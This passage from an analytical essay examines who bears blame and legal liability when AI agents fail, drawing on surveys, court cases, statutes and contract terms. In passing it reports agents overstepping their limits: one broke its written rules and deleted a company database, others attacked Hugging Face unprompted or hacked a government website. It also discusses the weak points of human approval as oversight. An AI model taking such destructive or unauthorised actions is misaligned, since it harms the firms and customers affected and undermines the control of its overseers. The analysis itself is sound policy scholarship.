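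Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argued against laws requiring human approval of every action, saying that what matters is whether a person is in a position to intervene.

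That argument is reasonable, but the interruptions are only modest evidence that people can prevent harm. People most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An interruption also has to come in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted at least 45 minutes in January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes the previous autumn. Few people watch a screen for that long. Wharton Human-AI Research's *From Asking to Doing* describes users of OpenAI's coding agent who hand over tasks that would fill a day, and some who run three or more agents at once.

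Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies built on its models. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring but uncertain, because an AI model made the classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes in complex work are usually harder to spot afterwards.

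A person approving commands at these rates has very little control over any single one. People have much more control when they decide what the agent can access and which actions it must never take. Sometimes the operator makes those decisions, but often the employer does, or the vendor does through its default settings. Blaming whoever clicked "approve" therefore tends to miss the people whose choices mattered more.

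Auto mode moves some of the control to the vendor, whose automated check now decides which actions go ahead. If the check lets a deletion through, the case for blaming the vendor is stronger than if a person had approved it. But Anthropic still advises users to manually review high-stakes changes to live systems, and after an accident it could point to that advice, much as Tesla points to its instructions to drivers. The advice is easier to follow than the old system was, because a person who reviews a few important changes a day is less likely to stop reading them. But the advice works only if the user can tell in advance which tasks are high-stakes, and the agent at PocketOS was doing a routine job in a test environment.

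### Whom managers would hold responsible

Surveys of managers show no consistent view of who should be responsible when AI systems go wrong. In the largest recent study, Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the market research firm GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees of large American companies. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that the managers were split and said it was unclear who should be responsible for the failures of more autonomous systems.

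The question already affects many of them. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 67% use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, though only 17% let agents act autonomously. In Lichtenberg's *‘The amazement is kind of wearing off a little bit’* (2026), 72% of managers and more senior staff said their focus had shifted from producing work to managing what AI produces, as did 82% of vice-presidents and above. Sonny Tambe, who helped lead the study and is doing economic research at OpenAI while on sabbatical, told Lichtenberg that companies had paid too much attention to what agents can do and too little to what anyone can verify.

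According to Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), the 2026 study was the first in the series to compare leaders with junior and mid-level employees. Among leaders, 78% thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of the employees agreed. This gap could affect blame, because a manager who believes that staff know how to use an agent will more readily blame a mistake on carelessness, while the employee who made it may feel that nobody explained the agent's limits.

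Other surveys differ on who should be blamed. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, covered several for accountants, whose answers included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board. IBM's research also found British firms divided over where responsibility lies, according to Moore (2026) in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries, and 37% described the ownership of AI-related leadership decisions as inconsistent or unclear, according to Sugue (2026) in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*.

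These results don't necessarily conflict, because the questions differ. The Conference Board's figure concerns who makes decisions about AI, not who takes the blame for an error. A manager might also think the board *should* answer for a failed agent but expect that the engineer *would*. Surveys about hypothetical failures are a poor guide to what a company does after a real one, when customers are angry and some of the people assigning blame could be blamed themselves.

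### "Kevin made a mistake"

Some companies now describe agents as colleagues. The researcher Emma Wiles surveyed 1,261 managers and executives in human resources and finance. According to the magazine SUCCESS, 31% said they presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said their company listed agents on its organisation charts.

Wiles and her colleagues also tested how the label affects managers' checking. They gave the managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents that contained planted errors. One group thought the author was an unnamed AI tool, another thought it was a human colleague called Alex, and the third thought it was an AI team member called Alex-3. The third group caught fewer mistakes, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. Managers in that group were also 44% more likely to pass the work on for further review instead of checking it themselves.

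Passing work on to a second reader may catch what the first one missed, but it is dangerous if each reader relies on the next. One participant said colleagues blamed an AI system called Kevin whenever errors appeared, saying "Kevin made a mistake". Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG) told Fortune (2026) that employees felt able to shift accountability onto AI with human traits, and that companies must not allow this.

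In Glean's *The Work AI Index* (2026), a larger survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, 28% blamed their own mistakes on AI. This suggests that the habit is fairly common, though Glean sells workplace AI. The result agrees with Dong and Bocian's finding that people hold an AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. It also suggests a risk for employees who treat the agent as a colleague, since they may check its work less and customers and managers may still blame them for its mistakes.

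Asana, which sells work-management software, gives the opposite advice about labels. Startups Magazine reports that Asana believes companies must treat agents as teammates to benefit from them. Asana also wants companies to define responsibilities, and says employees hesitate to delegate when nobody is responsible for mistakes, which narrows the disagreement. Wiles's experiment is better evidence on the label itself because it compared identical documents, but it did not test whether clearly assigned duties would cancel out the label's effect.

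### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Some employees have to answer for an AI system they neither launched nor approved. Christine P. Lee, Min Kyung Lee and Bilge Mutlu interviewed 16 American workers about this for a November 2026 conference paper. The SmarterArticles blog post *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes the paper in detail. Six of the workers were in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had spent at least three months using a system that supports or makes decisions. The interviews took place at work and lasted about an hour and a half.

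The researchers found three arrangements. In the first, the AI was an assistant, and a professional such as a doctor made the final decision and answered for it. In the second, the AI was an arbiter that made the decision itself, for example by refusing a loan, and the worker had to explain the result to the customer. In the third, the AI acted as a manager whose schedule or allocation became the default, and workers had to justify departing from it.

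The gap between authority and accountability was widest when the AI was an arbiter. A finance worker said the system makes the decision, but "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer." Workers wanted explanations they could pass on, including what the customer could do to get a different answer. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system could not detect, such as a bankruptcy after a medical emergency. Without these, they could not change the decision or properly explain it.

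A separate multi-year field study found much the same in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić wrote in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026 that companies expect workers to justify and defend AI decisions they did not make. When workers could no longer learn from the people they explained the decisions to, they tended to feel pressure to accept the AI's answer.

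These workers partly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. They face customers' anger about a system they don't control, but explaining a decision is less serious than taking the blame for it. Neither study measured how often employers punished anyone. The 16 interviews covered deliberately contrasting cases, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. The researchers did not speak to customers, who may understand that the worker did not refuse the loan.

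### Discipline, dismissal and the Post Office

Few cases of employers disciplining staff over an AI error are public. Most of the clear examples involve people who used a chatbot themselves and did not check its answers. In 2025 the Utah Court of Appeals sanctioned the lawyer responsible for a filing that cited a case ChatGPT had invented, even though an unlicensed law clerk had drafted the filing and the firm had dismissed the clerk. The same year, a law firm dismissed a partner who had broken the firm's policy by using ChatGPT in a case for the Chicago Housing Authority and had cited an invented case.

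Both cases became public because courts had to deal with the false citations. When an agent damages a company's own systems, there may be no outside record of what happened to the employee. No engineer is publicly known to have been dismissed over the Replit, Kiro, PocketOS or OpenAI incidents. Companies may be treating these failures as system problems or disciplining people quietly, and the public record doesn't show which.

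The Post Office scandal in Britain shows how frontline staff can suffer when an organisation trusts its software more than its people. From 1999 the Post Office required its branch managers to use Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded that branch managers repay the money. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, but the managers had little access to the records that could have provided it. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people, most of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself. The High Court found in 2019 that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions. Horizon was ordinary software rather than an AI agent, and an agent that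 deletes a database usually leaves more obvious traces. But a worker accused over an agent's mistake could have the same difficulty getting evidence if only the employer or the vendor can see the logs.

### Should one person own each agent?

Management advice increasingly recommends naming one accountable person for each agent. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and BCG asked 29 AI experts whether responsible governance "that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". According to SmarterArticles, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore, who agreed, argued that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for firms and governments to avoid responsibility.

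Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management accepted the approach except for high-stakes decisions. The 72% represents only 21 people, whom the organisers chose, and it reflects their judgement about governance rather than evidence of how companies behave. People who agree that an agent can't be responsible may also still disagree about which human should be.

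The article about the panel recommends naming a human accountable for every decision, because courts, regulators and boards will want someone to hold responsible. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles similarly says that a person owns every agent and will have to answer for what it does, so companies should make this explicit before anything goes wrong. As with the rule for senior managers that Danaher considered, owners who know in advance that they will have to answer for an agent have a reason to insist on safeguards. Naming an owner also lets customers and colleagues know whom to call when the agent must be stopped. Without a named owner, blame may fall on whoever happened to be nearest.

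SmarterArticles objects that the owner may be an employee who did not design the system, cannot fully inspect it and has little power to stop it. Medsker and Virmani similarly worry that junior operators on short-term contracts, whose unseen corrections help make a supposedly autonomous system reliable, may be liable when it fails. Naming such a person as the owner would create a moral crumple zone in advance. It could also make the company less careful, since managers who already know who will take the blame have less reason to pay for safeguards.

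In Wiles's experiment, people checked less carefully when a label made the AI seem like a colleague. The experiment did not test whether naming an owner makes that person check better, so it doesn't settle the argument. Anthropic's experiment suggests that being willing to check would not be enough for an owner who has to approve hundreds of commands a day.

Much therefore depends on what powers come with the title. An owner who can restrict the agent's access, refuse to deploy it and shut it down has real control over the risk and can fairly be expected to answer for using those powers badly. Senior staff usually hold these powers, but a senior manager may own hundreds of agents and know little about any of them. The engineer who works with an agent every day knows it much better but often cannot change its permissions.

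To address this problem, the panel article next recommends extending responsibility to the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it should do. That is fairer than leaving everything to one person, but harder to put into practice than putting one person's name on a form. One solution would be to name different people for different decisions, with a manager answering for the agent's permissions and an engineer for checking its results. In the dental case, the engineer would answer for approving the deletion, and a manager would have to explain why the agent had a password that allowed it.

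## Law and contracts: who is made to pay

A company can decide in advance which manager is accountable for an agent's permissions, but that decision does little to help a customer seeking compensation for lost data. The customer will usually sue a company, because an individual engineer could rarely pay. In the dental case, the clinic has three main possible claims, each depending on different facts about what people did.

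### Three ways to sue over deleted data

The clinic's most obvious claim is for negligence against the software firm, which had a duty to look after the clinic's records. The firm gave the agent a password that allowed deletions and let it run commands unchecked, which is good evidence of carelessness. After the well-publicised deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the firm would struggle to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. It could reply that the clinic had switched off its nightly export, which would reduce the damages in many places.

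Suing the tool vendor or the model developer would be harder. The clinic has no contract with either, and American and English courts are often reluctant to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial and the claimant has no close relationship with the defendant. The clinic could avoid this obstacle if deleting data counted as property damage, but the law on that is unsettled.

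The standard of reasonable care also changes. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which warns that what seems reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards are firmer. Replit and Railway both added safeguards after their incidents. As more vendors do so, the others will find it harder to defend a tool that deletes live data without confirmation.

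In a product liability claim, the clinic would argue that the tool was defective because it had no confirmation step, or that the vendor had not warned users about its limits. Florida's attorney general has used this theory in a lawsuit against OpenAI. But American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Product liability also developed mainly to deal with injuries and damaged belongings, and courts generally don't use it to compensate a business for financial loss alone. A patient who had an allergic reaction because the clinic had lost her notes would therefore have a stronger claim than the clinic.

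Under the rule that makes employers liable for their staff, the software firm pays if the engineer carelessly approved the deletion. If the engineer followed company policy, there may be no careless employee for the firm to be liable for, and the agent can't count as one because it is not a legal person. The clinic would then have to show that the firm itself was careless when it set the policy and handed over the password.

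Courts could reach a similar result through agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether the company that deployed an AI agent had authorised its conduct. The software firm had authorised a repair but not the loss of four years of records. However, an employer usually pays when an employee does an authorised job badly, and a court might well treat the agent's mistake the same way. Agency law can also apply to vendors. In a case against Workday, which sells human resources software, a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

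If all the firms took reasonable care and the tool was not defective, the clinic could still lose every claim and would then bear the loss itself. This is a legal counterpart of the responsibility gap, although it can also happen with ordinary software.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Firms sometimes try to avoid liability by distancing themselves from what the machine did. Just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked from that answer, they could not claim after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

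In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, so the airline was as responsible for the chatbot's answers as for the site's ordinary pages.

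The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's interpretation of Air Canada's argument. According to the decision, the airline had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also have freed it from liability for information from its human staff. Later accounts attributed the phrase to the airline itself. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, reprints a news report that does this.

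The ruling does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case badly. Rivers found the airline negligent because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so a company with good evidence of careful testing might have done better. He rejected Air Canada's contract defence only because the airline had described the relevant terms without providing them. The decision therefore doesn't establish that a company must pay for every mistake its chatbot makes, or that it cannot use a contract to limit what it owes.

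### California's ban on one defence

California has made the same principle law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which AB 316 introduced on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not assert that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The state Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1, although the Senate's analysts knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded. One of the sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades for the courts to settle the matter. The main opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, accepted the bill's aim but feared that it would exclude any evidence about the AI system, even evidence that helped show who else was at fault.

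The final text addresses much of that concern, because a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

These exceptions leave much room to shift blame. The vendor in the dental case could not use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could argue from much the same facts that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. It could also argue that the engineer should have left the approval requests on and that the clinic should have kept a copy. The last two arguments shift blame towards people closer to the harm, much as blame leakage did in the mock-jury experiment.

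The ban also applies to people who merely use AI. If the clinic sued the engineer personally, the engineer could not defend themselves by saying that the agent had acted autonomously, even if it had run a command the engineer never saw. The engineer would have to argue instead that they had taken reasonable care.

### The FTC chairman's hammer

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has not issued a rule on AI agents, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has compared them to tools. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. According to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), Ferguson said he would resist the idea that agents have "wills and desires of their own" and that "the man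 who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

Ferguson also said audit trails had shown that agents which supposedly broke loose "were instructed to go do things and they did it". This does not fit two of the best-documented incidents. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the PocketOS agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. People had therefore still given it the ability to do damage, which is a better argument for holding people responsible than the claim that agents only follow instructions.

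Ferguson's hammer comparison is also too simple, because an agent often chooses how to reach a goal, while a hammer just hits whatever its user swings it at. The comparison fits the user in Carro and Lagnado's experiments who ordered the AI to hack a bank, but it is little help with the user who asked only for money.

It is also unclear whom Ferguson would hold responsible. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers, but argues that the same reasoning applies to anyone who gives an agent an instruction. In a company that uses agents, that is often an ordinary team. A regulator who refuses to blame the machine could therefore end up blaming the engineer who typed the request. Brinsa avoids this by considering separately who set the agent's default behaviour, who supplied its credentials and who made the request.

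Ferguson's record suggests he would not hold developers liable for everything people do with their products. In 2024, as a commissioner, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought the provider of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it illegally. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the agency now pursues companies for false claims about their AI but does not impose broad restrictions on tools merely because someone could misuse them.

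Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws, and his remarks are not binding, but they may indicate how the FTC will use its existing powers. A week later, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the agency had reportedly opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised an agent's task and what limits applied. Such logs could also protect an engineer from unfair blame, but only if the engineer can see them. The Post Office's branch managers mostly could not see the logs in their cases.

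### Dividing responsibility between firms

When an automated system causes harm, its developer and deployer can blame each other. A Colorado act passed in 2026 covers discrimination claims over consequential decisions, such as hiring, that an automated system has materially influenced. It requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault".

A developer is liable under this rule only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Suppose an employer buys a tool for summarising job applications and uses it to reject applicants automatically. If the developer never suggested this use, the employer will probably bear the fault alone. If the developer advertised it, the advertisement becomes evidence against the developer, much as Elon Musk's statements did against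 Tesla in the Benavides case.

Colorado also voids any term in a contract between the two firms that makes one cover the other's liability for the other's own discriminatory acts. An exception applies to developers that met the act's disclosure rules and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. The firms can still buy insurance. More generally, the use of automated technology in a consequential decision is no defence under any state or federal law.

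The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general completes the necessary rules by then, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It replaces a broader Colorado law that included a duty of reasonable care. It would not help the dental clinic, whose complaint is not about discrimination.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers far more kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. As Hennis explains, people can claim without proving fault if a defective product injures them, damages their property or destroys data they do not use for work. If a defect caused an agent to delete a family's photographs, the family could claim. The clinic could not claim for its appointments and treatment notes, because they are work data.

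Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. A software firm that rebuilt a vendor's agent for its own customers could therefore take on the vendor's liability. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business that loses data because of an AI agent must therefore rely mainly on its contracts and national law.

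Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution and also establishes in advance which company is responsible. A car needs official authorisation to count as self-driving, and a company, usually its manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how it drives. The authorities can fine that company or suspend the authorisation if the car no longer meets the required standard. Journeys in which nobody on board is expected to take over also need a licensed operator.

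An earlier British law, from 2018, covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so the victim does not have to wait while the insurer and the manufacturer argue. The 2024 Act is not yet fully in force, and the government plans to finish implementing it in the second half of 2027.

A similar scheme for coding agents would be hard to design. The authorised company can test a self-driving car as a complete system, but the dental firm's agent combined one company's model, another's tool and a password from the dental firm itself. No company tested that combination before the agent deleted the records.

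### How contracts move the cost

A company that is liable to a victim may be able to pass the cost to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues treat how a model's developer and the company deploying it divide that cost mainly as a matter for contract law, because both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate. That assumption fits Microsoft and OpenAI but is less realistic for a small dental-software firm that accepted a vendor's standard terms by ticking a box.

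Standard terms for AI tools commonly make the customer responsible for checking the output and for how its staff use the tool. They often exclude compensation for lost data and profits, and cap the vendor's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. In 2024 OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Many AI vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but those promises do not cover a deleted database.

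Terms may also include an indemnity, which requires the customer to reimburse the vendor if a third party sues over the customer's use of the product. Suppose the clinic loses $300,000, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the software firm, 30% on the tool vendor and 10% on the clinic. Each defendant owes only its own share. The clinic pays the software firm $12,000 a year. Depending on the contracts, the loss could end up divided like this:

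| Contract terms | Clinic bears | Software firm bears | Tool vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| None that affect liability | $30,000 | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| The software firm must indemnify the vendor | $30,000 | $270,000 | $0 |
| The same indemnity, and the clinic's contract caps the software firm's liability at one year's fees | $198,000 | $102,000 | $0 |

In the last row, the software firm pays the clinic only $12,000 for its own share. The vendor pays the clinic $90,000 and recovers that sum from the software firm. The clinic was 10% at fault but bears 66% of the loss. Neither firm has blamed the agent, so California's ban on that defence would not change the result.

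Courts do not enforce every such term; for example, they may refuse to apply a cap after deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence. Frankfurt Kurnit also notes that contracts between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", and that courts may scrutinise a disclaimer by a party that designed or controlled the agent. An injured patient could therefore sue the vendor whatever the software firm had signed. An indemnity also protects the vendor only as far as the customer can pay. If the software firm went bankrupt, the vendor would bear its own $90,000.

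Insurance could cover some of the loss, but the software firm would usually need a cyber or professional liability policy, because the standard American general liability policy excludes damage to electronic data. Since January 2026, insurers have also had the option of excluding generative AI, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts standard policies. Some specialists sell cover for AI errors, but a small firm may not realise what its own policy excludes until after an agent has deleted data.

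### Should developers pay without proof of fault?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Under strict liability, developers would have to pay for harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Ohm also thought existing consumer protection and negligence law could deal with some cases.

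He was more doubtful about hacking laws, which often require proof of intent. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, requires that a person "intentionally" access a computer. The act can restrict an agent that does what its developer intended. In March 2026 a federal court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which logged in to people's Amazon accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, PYMNTS reports. The case went to an appeals court. The act is much harder to apply to the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it.

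The Republican senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, has proposed a more limited rule. His planned bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, so the civil part of the bill might add little to the claims the clinic already has under state law. But it would put some responsibility on the companies that use agents as well as those that build them.

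One argument for strict liability is that victims can rarely see how a developer trained or tested its system. In a negligence case, they have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, but the developer holds most of the evidence. OpenAI published a lot about its failings after the Hugging Face incident, but another company might not. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, though the developer could still dispute what caused the harm.

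Strict liability would also change developers' incentives. Under negligence law, a developer that takes reasonable care pays nothing when its agents delete a database. If it had to pay for each deletion, it would have a reason to look for safeguards that courts don't yet require, or to keep agents away from tasks they often get wrong. Frontline staff might benefit too, because a victim could be paid without anyone proving that a particular engineer was careless, though the employer could still discipline the engineer.

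The main argument against strict liability for developers is that they often cannot control how people use their products. The model developer in the dental case did not know about the password. If the developer had to pay for the whole loss, the software firm would have less reason to restrict the agent's access. Reducing the developer's payment to reflect the deployer's fault would help, but would bring back many of the arguments about fault that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

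An agent on a cheap subscription can destroy data worth millions, and developers facing unlimited claims might raise prices or withdraw useful features. The US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about driver assistance in the Benavides appeal. At the hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst emphasised competition with China. The remarks that Roll Call quotes are a reason to study how much any liability rule would slow American companies, but they include no estimate.

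As a compromise, Nguyen and colleagues propose that companies and individuals who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care be jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full award from any one of them. Under participant P033's second answer in the leaked-manuscript case, joint liability would let the manuscript's author collect $75,000 of a $100,000 loss from the deployer, instead of $30,000, if the user had no money.

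A deployer that was 30% at fault would then pay 75% of the loss, which may seem unfair. Nguyen and colleagues explain joint liability with an example in which a defendant who is 1% at fault could have to pay $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. The reply is that someone has to bear the loss when a user's bank account is emptied, and a careless company deserves less sympathy than the victim. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the proposal would not help the victim, but strict liability could, provided the victim could show that the AI caused the harm.

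Under either rule, companies could still use indemnities to pass the cost on. A developer that had to compensate the clinic, for example, could recover the money from the software firm unless lawmakers also restricted indemnities, as Colorado has done for discrimination claims.
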